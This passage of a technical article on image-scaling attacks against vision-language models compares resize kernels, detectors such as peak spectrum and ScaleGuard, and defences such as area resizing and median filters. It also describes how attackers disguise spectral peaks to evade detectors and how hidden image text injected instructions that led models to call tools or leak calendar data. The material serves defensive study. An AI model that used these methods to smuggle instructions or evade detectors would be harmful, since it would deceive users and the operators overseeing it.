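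| Antialiased bilinear | 127.5 | A checkerboard of 126 and 129 |

At β = 2, plain and antialiased bilinear give the same answer, so a test suite with only that ratio would not detect that antialiasing was off. At β = 3, upgrading to torchvision 0.17 would have changed the resized checkerboard from 0 and 255 to 126 and 129 for a developer who resized tensors with the default settings.

Concentric circles that get finer towards the edge test many spacings and directions at once. False rings appear where aliasing begins. Parmar and colleagues found that even a single circle, reduced by a factor of 8, showed aliasing from the plain kernels.

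A slanted edge reveals small changes in position. Suppose a nearly vertical black-and-white edge moves one pixel sideways for every 16 rows of the output. If an upgrade shifts the sampling positions by 0.375 of a pixel horizontally, each step in the edge moves up or down by about six rows, which is easy to measure. The same edge also shows how much the kernel blurs and whether its negative weights leave a bright or dark fringe.

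The suite should also include sizes on either side of a change in layout. *Reading Right, Answering Wrong* (2026) describes a good design that uses pairs of images differing by one pixel in height or width, where the extra pixel makes the VLM switch to a different number of tiles or tokens. Each pair has a control pair that also differs by one pixel but keeps the same layout. With Qwen3.5's rounding rule, for example, a height of 2000 pixels is reduced slightly to 1984, while a height of 2001 is enlarged slightly to 2016.

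The charts should be stored as PNG files to test the resize and JPEG files to test the decoder, along with the model view that the approved version produced from each. The test should run in the production environment and cover every input type the program uses, including Pillow images and tensors.

If the hashes match after an upgrade, the output has not changed on these charts. If they differ but no pixel has changed by more than one level, rounding is the likely cause. If the difference is larger, a person needs to decide whether to accept the new version, and can look at the charts to see whether the kernel, the positions or the size changed. Accepting the new version means recalculating the thresholds, because the clean images will have different scores.

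### When the provider keeps the tensor

Customers of a hosted model normally can't capture the input tensor. Their best alternative is to pre-size the image with a known antialiased kernel, reducing it to a size that the provider's documented rule leaves unchanged, and then save and inspect exactly what they send.

For the older Claude models, the customer can submit the claim form at 924×1306 pixels with ten white rows added at the bottom, which matches the padded size in the earlier inventory. According to Anthropic's published rule, its servers then don't resize or pad the file. The customer can compare this file with a reference and show it to a person.

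Pre-sizing still relies on the documentation being correct and complete. It also doesn't prevent a service from making an additional small overview, as OpenAI's does for GPT-4.1. Token counts can confirm the expected number of patches or tiles, but not which kernel the service used.

Trail of Bits says its test charts were typically enough to determine both the resize algorithm and its implementation, but it doesn't report how often the method failed.

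An operator can run a simpler check on its own deployment with the page of black dots, adjusted to the size that the provider documents. The operator places the dotted square in a random corner and asks the model which corner is dark. A model that guesses will be right one time in four, so it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving five correct answers in a row. The operator should also send a page with an ordinary black square, which the model should find, and a blank page, on which it should find nothing.

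Correct answers would be strong evidence that the service copies isolated pixels. Wrong answers would be much weaker evidence against this, because the dots match only one ratio and one set of sampling positions, and the service could be using a plain kernel at a slightly different size. The model may also fail to mention a square that is in its input.

These tests can't recover the exact pixel values, the normalisation constants or the rounding, and they are unlikely to distinguish one antialiased kernel from another. They also can't show that every request is preprocessed the same way, since a provider may run several software versions at once or change the resize without renaming the model. The operator should date the results and repeat the tests regularly.

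Trail of Bits recommends always showing users a preview of the input the model actually receives, including in command-line tools and APIs. Until a provider offers one, operators who need an exact record of that input have to run an open model on servers where they can capture the input tensor.

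## Detecting a planted pattern in a single image

Comparing the model view with a reference resize requires access to the pipeline and some care with alignment. Someone screening a million stored uploads, or a training set from an outside contractor, needs a quicker test that gives a yes or no from a single file. Quiring and colleagues argued in 2023 that such tests are useful even where a better resize would neutralise the pattern, because without a test nobody would learn that an attack is under way. A detector can also protect a closed product whose resize the operator can't change.

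Kernel-dependent patterns leave two traces in the source image. Frequency methods measure the regular grid that the changed pixels form, and spatial methods measure how much those pixels differ from their neighbors. Size-dependent patterns don't need to leave either trace, so detecting them requires a different kind of test.

### Peaks at multiples of the output size

A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves. Its magnitude spectrum shows how strong each wave is, usually with the broadest waves in the middle and finer ones further out. The distance from the centre is the number of cycles per image, the same unit as in the hybrid pictures.

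Suppose a plain kernel reduces an 896×896 image to 224×224. The ratio β is 4, so the resize samples at one position in every four, and a planted pattern changes pixels at that spacing. Anything that repeats every four pixels repeats 224 times across the image. It therefore produces a peak 224 places from the centre of the spectrum, and further peaks at multiples of 224. Along an axis with source length n and output length n′, Quiring and colleagues give the positions as

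c + k·n′, for whole numbers k from −β/2 to β/2

where c is the centre. Here c is 448 and k runs from −2 to 2, which gives 0, 224, 448, 672 and 896. The spectrum has only positions 0 to 895 and wraps around at the edge, so 896 is the same place as 0. That leaves four positions on each axis and 16 in the whole spectrum. One of them is the centre, which is bright in every image, so there are 15 to check.

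Larger reductions produce more peaks. For the 2481×3507 claim form reduced to CLIP's 224×224, the formula gives 164 peak positions besides the centre. When β isn't a whole number, the spacing of the sampled pixels alternates, which adds weaker peaks between the main ones, but the main peaks stay at the formula's positions.

Quiring and colleagues built two detectors on this formula. Peak spectrum takes a small window around each expected position, averages the values in all the windows and ranks that average against the rest of the spectrum. A very high rank suggests a planted pattern. Peak distance divides the spectrum into one block per expected peak, finds the strongest point in each block and averages its distance from the expected position. If the image contains a planted pattern, the average distance should be close to zero. In an ordinary photograph the spectrum fades outwards, so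 the strongest point in a block tends to lie on the side nearest the centre, about 112 places from the expected position in this example.

Knowing the expected positions matters because clean images have peaks too. One of the paper's examples is a photograph of a car's radiator grille. If the bars repeat every seven pixels, an 896-pixel image has a peak at 128 cycles, far from the expected position at 224. A fabric that repeats every four pixels would have a peak at 224 and could be mistaken for a planted pattern. JPEG compression may be a more common problem. It uses 8×8-pixel blocks, so visible block edges produce peaks at multiples of 112, and every second one coincides with an expected position. A heavily compressed upload could therefore raise false alarms at β = 4 or β = 8.

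The formula depends on the two sizes, not on the kernel, so customers of OpenAI and Anthropic can use it even though the companies' documentation gives sizes but no kernels.

### Repairing the sampled pixels

Spatial methods require knowing how the resize samples the image. For example, plain bilinear scaling reduces a row of twelve pixels to four (β = 3) by copying pixels 1, 4, 7 and 10. If all twelve pixels start at 200 and somebody makes pixels 4 and 7 black, the small copy is 200, 0, 0, 200.

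One test shrinks the image, enlarges it again and compares the result with the original. Repeating each pixel of the shrunken row three times produces six black pixels (3 to 8) where the original row had two. The enlarged and original rows differ by 200 levels at four of their twelve pixels, which gives a PSNR of 6.9 decibels.

Another test, the clean filter, replaces each sampled pixel with a value from its unsampled neighbours, such as their median. This returns pixels 4 and 7 to 200. The repaired row differs from the source in two places, and the PSNR between them is 9.9 decibels.

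If pixels 3 to 8 are all black because the page has a thick bar there, both tests find no difference. But a ruled line one pixel thick at pixel 4 would fail both tests, just as a planted pixel does. These false alarms are a minor problem in photographs but probably a serious one on forms.

The earliest proposals used the shrink-and-enlarge test with cruder comparisons. Xiao and colleagues suggested comparing histograms, which count the pixels at each of the 256 grey levels, and colour scattering, which is the average distance of the pixels at each grey level from the image centre. Quiring and Rieck found that neither comparison detected a small black square planted in one corner, because the square changed too little of the image.

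Detecting small marks requires comparing the images patch by patch. The patch-clean filter shrinks the original and repaired images, then uses the gap between average and lowest patch PSNR described earlier. A targeted version keeps the images at full size but compares only the sampled pixels in each patch, because the unsampled pixels are identical in both images and would obscure the difference.

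### Nineteen detectors on the same photographs

Quiring and colleagues compared 19 detection methods. They hid randomly chosen ImageNet photographs in one another and kept only images that met both of the attacker's goals. This left 585 attack images for each of seven combinations of library and kernel: nearest, bilinear and bicubic in OpenCV and TensorFlow, and nearest in Pillow. Another 585 photographs were clean examples. They used half of each set to choose thresholds that gave 1% false alarms, and the other half for testing.

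In the tests, the hidden picture either replaced the entire model view, appeared in it at 30% opacity, or was a black box that filled 225 of the view's 50,176 pixels. Half the test images were clean, so a detector that flagged nothing would score 50%.

| Detector | Whole image | 30% overlay | Small box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak distance | 100.0% | 99.7% | 81.0% |
| Peak spectrum | 99.9% | 99.7% | 89.8% |
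| Clean filter (median, SSIM) | 99.8% | 93.5% | 50.2% |
| Shrink and enlarge, histogram | 98.9% | 92.5% | 50.4% |
| Shrink and enlarge, PSNR | 98.5% | 60% or less | 49.7% |
| Targeted patch-clean filter | 96.5% | 60% or less | 76.4% |
| Patch-clean filter | 50.0% | 60% or less | 75.7% |

Several simple methods detected whole-image changes almost perfectly. The patch-clean filter failed on these changes because it measures whether one patch stands out from the average, and none does when every patch has changed. On the small box, the ranking reversed, and most spatial methods did no better than chance.

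These figures are accuracies, not the share of attacks caught, although the paper's introduction calls the 89.8% a detection rate of 90%. Clean images make up half of the score and are easy to classify correctly with a 1% threshold. The accuracies and false-alarm rates imply that peak spectrum caught about 81% of the boxes, peak distance 63%, and the two patch filters a little over half.

The kernel affected the results on small marks. In TensorFlow, peak spectrum rose from 84.8% with nearest-neighbor to 94.4% with bilinear, because an attacker has to change more pixels and the peaks get stronger. The targeted patch filter fell from 86.2% with nearest-neighbor to 62.0% with bicubic, because it has more pixels to repair and fewer clean pixels to work from.

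Peak spectrum's score also varied with the mark, from 93.0% on a somewhat larger black circle to 78.8% on a rainbow-patterned box, whose mixed colours produce weaker peaks. Setting up the detector with one kind of mark and testing it on another hardly changed the results, so a defender doesn't have to guess the shape in advance.

Combining detectors helped less than one might expect. For the small box, peak spectrum and the targeted patch filter together caught 86.0% of attacks, with 2.0% false alarms. A majority vote among the three best methods produced no false alarms on this test set but caught only 69.7% of attacks.

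### When the attacker knows the detector

An attacker who knows that a detector measures peaks can try to disguise them. Quiring and colleagues tested peak spectrum on attack images with weakened peaks, and peak distance on images with misleading extra peaks. The table shows one fairly strong setting for peak spectrum and the mildest reported setting for peak distance.

| Detector | Change | Accuracy | Attack still worked | PSNR with innocent picture |
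|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak spectrum | Whole image | 63.1% | 83.7% | 18.0 dB |
| Peak spectrum | Small mark | 48.5% | 77.4% | 34.4 dB |
| Peak distance | Whole image | 61.9% | 99.3% | 19.4 dB |
| Peak distance | Small mark | 33.0% | 82.7% | 22.8 dB |

Without the disguise, peak spectrum scored 99.9% on whole-image changes and 87.1% on small marks in the same test. Peak distance, at 33.0%, appears to have caught almost none of the disguised small marks. The figures fit a test set in which about two thirds of the images were attacks, and a detector that labeled every image clean would score about 33% on such a set.

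Disguising whole-image changes made the pictures worse. The PSNR fell from 23.5 decibels to 18 or 19, and the pictures lost brightness and contrast. Hiding small marks from peak spectrum did less damage. The PSNR fell from 43.7 to 34.4 decibels, which is still a close match, and the planted mark triggered the attacker's chosen class as often as before.

The paper concludes that spatial methods withstand attackers who know about them, but it reports no measurements of this and relies on two arguments. First, enlarging an image uses every pixel of the small copy, so a picture that appears in the small copy must also appear in the enlarged one, where the comparison will reveal it. Second, for the pattern to survive the repair filters, an attacker would also have to change the neighbouring pixels, which makes the pattern visible at full size. The team's 2020 experiments with the same filters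 as a means of prevention support the second argument.

Both arguments are convincing for pixel-by-pixel comparison of whole-image changes, but they don't cover the histogram test. Quiring and Rieck defeated that test in 2020 with images whose content changed on resizing while the histogram stayed similar, so its 98.9% in the table above means little against an attacker who knows about the test. Quiring and colleagues acknowledge that the patch filters might miss a mark spread over several patches.

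The advice to run one detector of each kind follows from this and makes sense for whole-image changes. It is less reassuring for small marks because an attacker can disguise the peaks, leaving only the spatial detector, which misses nearly half of the attacks even when nobody is trying to evade it.

Ordinary JPEG compression can make planted marks harder to detect while leaving most of them working. At quality 50, peak spectrum's accuracy on small marks fell to 70.9%, but the marks still worked 74.0% of the time. If the upload service re-encodes files, the detector should run before re-encoding.

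### Decamouflage and its 99.9%

*Decamouflage* (Kim, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) had reported much better results for a simpler system, which takes a majority vote among three tests. The first shrinks the image and then enlarges it. The second applies a minimum filter, which replaces each pixel with the darkest value nearby and can bring out the hidden picture. The third counts bright points in the spectrum and flags any image with more than one, without calculating where the points should be.

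The team set its thresholds on one collection of photographs and tested them on 1,000 clean and 1,000 attack images from another. Accuracy was 99.9% when they used examples of the attack to set the thresholds and 99.8% when they used only clean images. Peak counting alone reached 98.9% and was the fastest test, taking 3 milliseconds per image on an ordinary desktop computer. The others took between 11 and 174 milliseconds.

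In the 2023 comparison, peak counting scored 50.0% with no false alarms, so it flagged no images, planted or clean. Quiring and colleagues note that clean photographs can have several peaks, which would explain false alarms but not missed attacks. The missed attacks may be due to a step in Decamouflage that discards everything beyond a fixed distance from the centre of the spectrum. The nearest attack peaks are one output length from the centre, so a distance that suits one model's input size could exclude every attack peak for another model. When Quiring and colleagues chose the threshold from their own data, peak counting improved to 76.7% on whole-image changes but stayed at chance on small marks.

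The other two tests did better. Shrinking and enlarging the image, with mean squared error as the measure, scored 98.5% on whole-image changes, close to the original claim. The minimum filter scored 85.2% with SSIM. Both did no better than chance on the small box, which Kim and colleagues had not tested.

The two teams also disagree about PSNR. It is calculated from the mean squared error and ranks images in the same order, so the two measures must separate clean from attack images equally well. Decamouflage's error threshold of about 1,715, for example, is equivalent to a PSNR of 15.8 decibels. Kim and colleagues nevertheless advise against PSNR because its values for clean and attack images overlapped heavily, although mean squared error separated the same images well. Quiring and colleagues found that the two measures performed identically in their own tests, and they suspect that an integer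 overflow in the earlier code caused the overlap.

### Reading the image at ten sizes

None of these detectors was designed for size-dependent patterns, which may leave no peaks and nothing to repair. Zhao and colleagues' ScaleGuard detector tests for the text itself.

ScaleGuard compares a 512-pixel view of the image with nine smaller ones, made at 256, 128 and 64 pixels with area, bicubic and Lanczos kernels. It rejects the image if text that is absent from the large view appears consistently in the small ones. The *SemVink* tests support this choice of sizes. Li and colleagues found that reducing their images to between 32 and 128 pixels helped, while even a prompt to zoom in or adjust the contrast at full size did not. In Zhao and colleagues' sweep, far more text was readable at 64 pixels than at 128, so the three 64-pixel copies probably account for most of the detections.

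Zhao and colleagues set ScaleGuard's thresholds on 30 attack and 30 clean images, then tested it on 70 of each. Without the detector, 43 of the 70 attacks (61.4%) succeeded. With it, 17 (24.3%) did. ScaleGuard rejected 28 attack images and none of the clean ones.

They then let an attacker adapt once by retraining the image generator on eight images that had got past the detector. On 40 new attacks, ScaleGuard cut the number that succeeded from 17 (42.5%) to 6 (15.0%), and it again rejected none of 40 clean images. It stopped about the same share of working attacks as before, 11 of 17 compared with 26 of 43. The retraining may have made little difference only because it was limited to one round with eight examples. A determined attacker could repeat the process many times.

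With the stricter judge, which required an exact match, ScaleGuard cut the attack success rate from 15.7% to 5.7% in the first test and from 17.5% to 7.5% after adaptation. The second drop is from seven images to three, so it could easily be chance.

The results on clean images are even less certain. A detector that wrongly rejects 4% of clean images has about a 6% chance of passing 70 in a row. With no rejections among 70, the usual 95% upper limit on the false-alarm rate is 4.2%, and with none among 40 it is 7.2%. Pooling the two sets would not help much, because the prompts for the 40 were also used for the 70. At a rate of 4.2%, a service that receives 10,000 pages a day would wrongly reject 420 of them. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean images with no rejections.

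The clean images were also counterparts of the generated scenes, not documents. A claim form is full of real text, and a VLM may misread a blurred heading the same way in several small copies. ScaleGuard could then flag the misreading as hidden text. In the 512-pixel view, which is supposed to show what a person sees, the form's twelve-point type would be about seven pixels high, so ordinary sentences might be hard to read.

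ScaleGuard examines ten views of every upload. The nine small copies together have slightly fewer pixels than the 512-pixel view, so image processing might only double. But the model must transcribe all ten views, and if the software first enlarges the small copies to 512 pixels, image processing also increases tenfold. Zhao and colleagues don't report how long the check takes, and they say that claiming it is useful in general would require latency measurements and a larger set of clean images.

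### How many alarms are real

Even a well-tested detector can produce mostly false alarms if planted images are rare. Let p be the share of uploads that are planted, d the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of clean images that it wrongly flags. The share of alarms that are real is

d·p ÷ (d·p + f·(1 − p))

Suppose one upload in 100,000 is planted, and a detector catches 90% of planted images but also flags 1% of clean ones. Among ten million uploads, it would flag 90 of the 100 planted images and 99,999 of the 9,999,900 clean ones, so about one alarm in 1,100 would be real. At half a minute per alarm, a reviewer would spend about nine hours on false alarms for each planted image found.

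Catching more attacks barely helps, because even if the detector caught all 100, only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would make about one alarm in 12 real, but to be confident that the rate was that low, an operator would need to test some 30,000 clean images without an alarm.

The figure of one planted upload in 100,000 is only an illustration, because nobody knows the true share and no attacks on real victims have been documented. An alarm is much more likely to be real when the file is already under suspicion. If one image in 1,000 from a particular contractor is planted, about one in 12 of the same detector's alarms will be real.

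Someone still has to review the alarms, and inspecting the full-size files is a poor way to do it. In *Image Scaling Attack Simulation*, Kelly, Flanery and Chamon (2024) showed 78 people with some computing background training images that contained hidden pictures, and asked them why an image classifier was performing badly. Only two said someone had tampered with the images, and five more mentioned noise. The researchers then explained the attack and the dots it leaves, and asked which of seven new images were affected. On average, people marked attacked images as affected 57% of the time and clean ones 37% of the time. The researchers had paired strongly contrasting pictures, which should have made the dots easier to see.

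A reviewer with those rates would raise the share of real alarms only from one in 1,100 to about one in 700. A better approach is to run the comparison from the previous section automatically on files flagged by a low-compute detector, then pass on only those whose model view contains words or shapes missing from the reference. The two stages won't fail independently, since a page of thin ruled lines can cause false alarms in both, but comparing the text in the two copies would rule out many of those pages.

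### Small text, documents and flexible input sizes

The 2020 and 2023 tests used small solid marks and photographs hidden in other photographs. Trail of Bits used instructions written as lines of text against Gemini, and no published test appears to cover text planted this way. Thin strokes change fewer pixels than a solid box of the same size, and the weaker result for the rainbow box suggests that a varied pattern is harder to detect. But a long instruction might be easier to detect than a single word because it would cover more of the image.

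ScaleGuard's tests on hidden text did not include this kind. If its bicubic and Lanczos copies are antialiased, all nine small views would suppress a pattern made for a plain kernel, and the detector would not reject the image. To cover both mechanisms, an operator could add a view made with the pipeline's own resize.

The photographs in the 2023 test were all for a model with a fixed 224×224 input. For a model that accepts many sizes, the expected peaks differ for each upload, so the detector must first repeat the pipeline's size calculation. When β is below 2, as it is for the claim form on newer Claude models, the formula gives only the central peak. The missing peaks matter less at such a low ratio, because a planted pattern is then hard to hide from a person.

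Tiles and overviews add more sizes to check. If a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate runs separately for an overview and two tile layouts, up to 3% of clean images could raise an alarm. Resizing an image twice changes which source pixels affect the final image, so a spatial detector set up for the second resize could repair the wrong pixels.

Quiring and colleagues also left out antialiased kernels because their detectors are meant for attacks that a person would overlook at full size. If nobody looks at the uploads, an attack on an antialiased resize could still reach the model. There are no published figures for how often these detectors would flag such an attack.

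## Choosing a resize and system limits that prevent the problem

After a detector flags a file, the system still has to handle it. Quiring and colleagues therefore argued in 2020 that detection was not enough, and looked for ways to make every upload safe to process. They proposed using either a kernel that reads all the source pixels or a filter that repairs the pixels a plain kernel reads. Both defenses work against kernel-dependent patterns, but not against size-dependent patterns or ordinary written instructions, so an operator also has to limit how far the system shrinks images and what the model can do.

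### Area and antialiased resizing

In the 2020 paper, the ideal kernel is at least β pixels wide, so that it skips no pixels, and it weights every pixel in its window equally. Area scaling meets both conditions. Pillow's stretched kernels meet only the width condition, but their overlapping windows also make an attack harder to hide.

The team then tested these resizes against an attacker who knew about them. Participants had noticed the hidden picture in every image made for Pillow's bilinear and bicubic kernels, so the researchers tried to make it less visible. They let the attack change two pixels freely and the others by at most 10 levels. Among 120 pairs of pictures at ratios between 4 and 5, the attack produced the target never with bilinear and once with bicubic, in an image that showed obvious traces of the target at full size.

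For area scaling, they tried two methods: spreading a small change over each block, and changing as few pixels as possible. Both always produced the intended small copy, but neither hid the changes to the original image. The average PSNR between the altered and original images was 8.6 decibels for the first method and 6.7 for the second, far below the 15-decibel threshold they used to count an attack as a failure. Even the second method usually had to change about half the pixels.

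An attacker who can choose any innocent picture does better. When the researchers matched each target with the most similar picture available and kept the 100 best new pairs, the averages rose to 16 and 12 decibels. They report that the target was still visible in every image. But 16 decibels just passes their numerical test, so the visibility finding depends on their inspection of the pictures. An attacker with a larger collection might also find closer matches.

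Lohn's main defence is TensorFlow's antialiasing flag. It stopped nearly all of his attacks, but he had made the attack images for the kernel without antialiasing and did not try to adapt them. Turning the flag on also lowered accuracy on clean images from 86.9% to 85.0% for Inception V3 and from 71.3% to 69.0% for VGG16, probably because antialiasing blurs the images.

Lohn also suggests shrinking images in several steps and describes this as Pillow's default, but Pillow's `resize()` normally uses one stretched kernel. Shrinking in several plain steps can also still copy single pixels at odd ratios. He points out that antialiasing is as easy for a malicious designer to turn off as it is for a careful one to turn on, which is a good reason to check the setting with test charts after every change.

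Even a kernel that reads every pixel can lose details. Cakiroglu and colleagues' method for making different images identical after resizing worked for 17 of the 20 configurations they examined. Area scaling therefore makes it hard to hide added content from a person, but it can't guarantee that the model receives everything the person sees.

### Median and random repair filters

Operators who can't change the kernel, perhaps because it is built into a product, can repair each image before resizing it, much as the clean-filter detector does. The filter replaces each pixel that the resize will read with a value from the unread pixels in a surrounding window of 2β × 2β pixels. The median filter uses the median of those unread pixels, and the random filter uses one chosen at random.

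Quiring and colleagues tested the filters on attack images that had worked against seven combinations of library and kernel. No attack succeeded against either filter. The table shows how often the classifier then gave the correct result for the innocent picture and for unmodified photographs.

| Filter | Attack images | Unmodified images |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 99.6–100% | 98.9–99.6% |
| Random | 88.1–97.7% | 89.1–98.0% |

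The median filter removes the faint traces of the hidden picture that area scaling leaves behind. Those traces can still make the classifier wrong, even though it no longer chooses the attacker's label.

An attacker who knows about the median filter has to change clean pixels as well, on average about half of those in a window. In the team's tests, the filter stopped the attack until the attacker could change 40% of the pixels in each window. Changing even 20% left clear traces, and participants identified the attack in the vast majority of images.

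These tests used photographs. On a document, the median filter would probably remove thin print as if it were damage. At β = 4 the window is 8 pixels wide, so a vertical stroke three pixels thick fills less than half of it, and the filter would turn the sampled black pixels white. A thin ruled line would vanish. The random filter would leave a scatter of black and white pixels instead. Both filters also need clean pixels to work from, but a plain bicubic kernel can use every pixel when β is below 4.

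### Attacks on the resize and the model together

The 2020 experiments assumed that an attacker wants to hide a completely different picture. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, 2022) showed that the resize can also help hide an adversarial example, in which case the model view still contains the right picture.

OpenCV's bilinear method reduced 672×672 photographs to 224×224 for a ResNet-50 classifier. The attacker could see only the classifier's final label and had to find a working change by sending queries. The table gives results after 20,000 queries. The size of a change is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, divided by β so that large and small images are comparable. An attack counted as a success if this size was at most 1.0.

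| Target of the attack | Success | Median size of change |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 53% | 0.94 |
| Plain resize and model | 90% | 0.28 |
| Median filter, plain resize and model | 67% | 0.68 |

Most of the gain comes from the ratio. At β = 3, OpenCV copies one pixel in nine, so an attacker can alter only those pixels, and the change should be a third as large by the measure in the table. In a second test, on faces, the median change was 3.1 times smaller at β = 3 and 5.1 times smaller at β = 5 than when the attack targeted the model alone.

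The median filter is weaker here because an adversarial example needs only small changes. Suppose the clean pixels in a window are 196, 198, 199, 200, 201, 202 and 204. An attacker has to change four of them by about 200 levels each to make the median black. The attacker can raise the median from 200 to 202 by changing one pixel by two levels and another by one. Quiring and colleagues noted in 2020 that the necessary changes are large only when the median and the attacker's target value are far apart.

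The joint attack also evaded all three tests in the Decamouflage detector. Gao and colleagues conclude that an attacker can exploit weaknesses in four of the five defences they examined, all except the random filter. Averaged over its random choices, that filter gives every pixel in a window equal weight, as area scaling does, so no small group of pixels has an unusual influence.

OpenCV's area scaling and Pillow's bilinear kernel also resisted attackers who had full knowledge of the model. Attacking the resize and the model together worked no better than attacking the model alone. The model is still vulnerable to ordinary adversarial examples, but these resize methods don't make them easier to hide.

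After the joint attacks, replacing the resize is, where possible, a better defence than the median filter, which looked like the best choice in 2020 because it preserved accuracy so well. Gao and colleagues also recommend replacing the resize, although they acknowledge that it may mean changing libraries or even retraining the model.

They also tested Tencent's commercial image service with 3,000 queries per image, which cost $1.18. This time the size of the change was limited to 2.0, and the joint attack succeeded on 51.7% of images, compared with 21.8% for the ordinary attack. The gap suggests that Tencent was still using a plain kernel when they tested it, although it had confirmed the original weakness in 2019.

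### Why the filters fail on size-dependent text

Zhao and colleagues tested generic filters on 100 images whose hidden text became readable after downscaling from 512 to 64 pixels. They used the same Qwen model and lenient judge as in the ScaleGuard tests.

| Treatment | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 68% |
| Area resizing | 67% |
| 3×3 median filter | 67% |
| JPEG at quality 75, then area resizing | 69% |
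| Gaussian blur | 67% |
| Random masking, majority of five runs | 68% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. With 100 images, the test could have missed a small benefit, but not one large enough to make any of these filters a useful defence.

The size-dependent mechanism explains the result, because the filters act on fine detail and the letters consist of broad areas of light and dark. The blur, which had a standard deviation of one pixel, leaves about 93% of the strength of a pattern with 32 cycles per image, the finest that a 64-pixel copy can hold. It removes over 99% of the finest detail in the 512-pixel image, but that detail was covering the letters.

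JPEG compression fails for a similar reason. It stores the average of each 8×8 block as a separate number, and reducing 512 pixels to 64 by area scaling produces exactly those averages. At quality 75, the usual compression settings keep the brightness averages accurate to within about half a level. A 3×3 median filter is also too small to affect a stroke that is wide enough to survive at β = 8.

Shrinking the image less works better than using a stronger blur, which could erase the letters but would also erase an ordinary heading of the same size. Attack success fell sharply in tests with larger copies, so an operator can set a minimum size for every copy the model receives, including overviews and thumbnails. If a system has to use tiny copies, comparing the image across sizes, as ScaleGuard does, is more useful than adding another filter.

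### Fixing the resize or limiting the system

Quiring and colleagues argue that a sound resize removes the root cause. They call this a rare success for defences in adversarial machine learning and attribute it to resizing's simple structure. Researchers can calculate exactly which pixels a kernel reads, but nobody can analyse a large neural network that completely.

Trail of Bits advises against trying to identify the least vulnerable algorithm and implementation, because attacks are not limited to nearest, bilinear and bicubic resizing. It recommends limiting the dimensions of uploads instead of shrinking images. If a system has to transform an image, users should see a preview of the image the model will receive. The company says the strongest defence is a system design that includes the confirmation step described earlier.

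The two positions suit different systems. An operator who controls the whole pipeline can calculate any kernel's weights, so the fact that other algorithms are also vulnerable is no reason to keep a bad one. Trail of Bits' advice is more convincing for a hosted model, because the customer can't inspect the resize and the provider may change it without notice. The advice also covers attacks that don't depend on the kernel.

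| Measure | Kernel-dependent pattern | Size-dependent pattern | Instruction already legible in the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area or antialiased resize | Hard to hide at full size | No protection | No protection |
| Median filter before a plain resize | Removes large changes, but not all small ones | No protection | No protection |
| Upload limit with no later resize | Prevents it from appearing | Prevents it from appearing | No protection |
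| Preview of the model view | Lets a person see it | Lets a person see it | Lets a person see it |
| Confirmation before sensitive actions | Limits the harm | Limits the harm | Limits the harm |

Trail of Bits' measures have gaps too. An upload limit fails if anything shrinks the image later, such as a service that makes its own overview. A preview doesn't help in an automatic system where nobody looks at it. Asking for confirmation would probably have stopped the Gemini CLI calendar leak, but it can't prevent a false transcription or a wrong label. The confirmation prompt should also describe exactly what will happen. "Email these calendar entries to this address?" gives the user a better chance of noticing an attack than "Allow Zapier?"

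System prompt instructions are a weaker safeguard than confirmation. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) tested images containing instructions designed to make a VLM call a tool. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 47% of the time against both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, and 85% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. A system prompt telling the model to treat the image as data lowered the success rate to 36% for GPT-5.5, 11% for Opus 4.7 and 14% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. No defence in the study, including JPEG compression and halving the resolution then enlarging the image again, brought the rate near zero for all three models. The attack did not depend on a resize, so even a perfect kernel would have left the instructions in the images readable.

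### The cost in small text

An antialiased kernel makes thin strokes paler, but a plain kernel can drop them, as it did with the table lines on the claim form. For OCR, a pale line is usually better than a missing one. If the result is too faint to read, the operator should shrink the page less instead of going back to a plain kernel.

Shrinking an image too far can sharply reduce a model's accuracy. *MM-OptBench* (2026) tested three VLMs on 780 optimisation problems that include images, and reduced the images in steps. Average accuracy changed little at first, from 16.1% at full size to 16.8% at 0.8 of the original width and height and 15.6% at 0.6. It then fell to 11.0% at 0.4 and 2.4% at 0.2. These results do not isolate the effect of the resize kernel.

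*Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026) tests how well VLMs recognise fonts and other typographic properties. Shrinking the images to a quarter of their original width and height lowered the scores of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash by more than 12 percentage points. Doubling the image size also lowered GPT-5.2's score, by 4.4 points, so the largest possible image isn't always best. Qwen3-VL-8B scored about the same at every size.

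Resizing can help an OCR engine on some documents but not others. In *Show, don't tell* (2026), it raised Tesseract's word-detection score from 0.69 to 0.76 on one set of handwritten pages but left it at 0.29 on a set of photographed handwriting. The best size also depends on the software version. *PP-OCRv6* (2026) tested text detectors on 600 images at seven sizes. At 2.83 times the original size, all the new models scored above 81%, while the previous version's server model scored 67%. OCR operators therefore have to choose a size by testing sizes on their own documents and engine.

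### Rejected uploads

If a customer told the service to reject every image it would otherwise shrink, it would reject many ordinary files. For example, it would reject a 4000×3000 phone photo, which newer Claude models reduce to 2212×1659.

*Know When to Zoom* measured the effect of such limits with 601 questions about small objects in large photos. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 50.7% correctly when given the original photos, partly because OpenAI's default setting rejected the largest ones. Splitting each photo into up to nine tiles avoided the rejections and raised the score to 83.7%. For the Claude and Gemini models in the test, whose services shrink large images instead of rejecting them, tiles added 11.1 to 14.5 points.

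Tiles therefore reduce both problems, since they preserve detail and need less shrinking. They use more tokens, but an operator may not need them for every image. With Claude, using tiles only after it gave an unsure answer scored within 1.4 points of always using them and needed 62–70% of the image tokens. This would be riskier with Gemini, which gave a confident wrong answer in 43–48% of the cases where detail had been lost, compared with 5–9% for Claude.

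Resizing images with an antialiased kernel before upload, as described earlier for hosted models, also avoids rejections. The app can then show the user the resized file before sending it.

### The kernel used in training, and speed

The safest choice is usually the antialiased version of the training kernel, because a mismatch with training can lower accuracy. If the developers resized the training images with Pillow, they already used that version. If they used a kernel without antialiasing, the operator should compare accuracy on labelled images before and after the change, and may have to retrain the model.

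Resizing an image in several steps instead of one can change a model's prediction. In Shocher's multi-step test, it changed the classifier's top prediction in 2% of cases with Pillow's Lanczos kernel, but in 29–39% with OpenCV's fixed-width bicubic and Lanczos kernels. Noise of the same strength changed at least as many predictions. These figures don't measure how often the prediction became wrong, so they can't replace an accuracy test.

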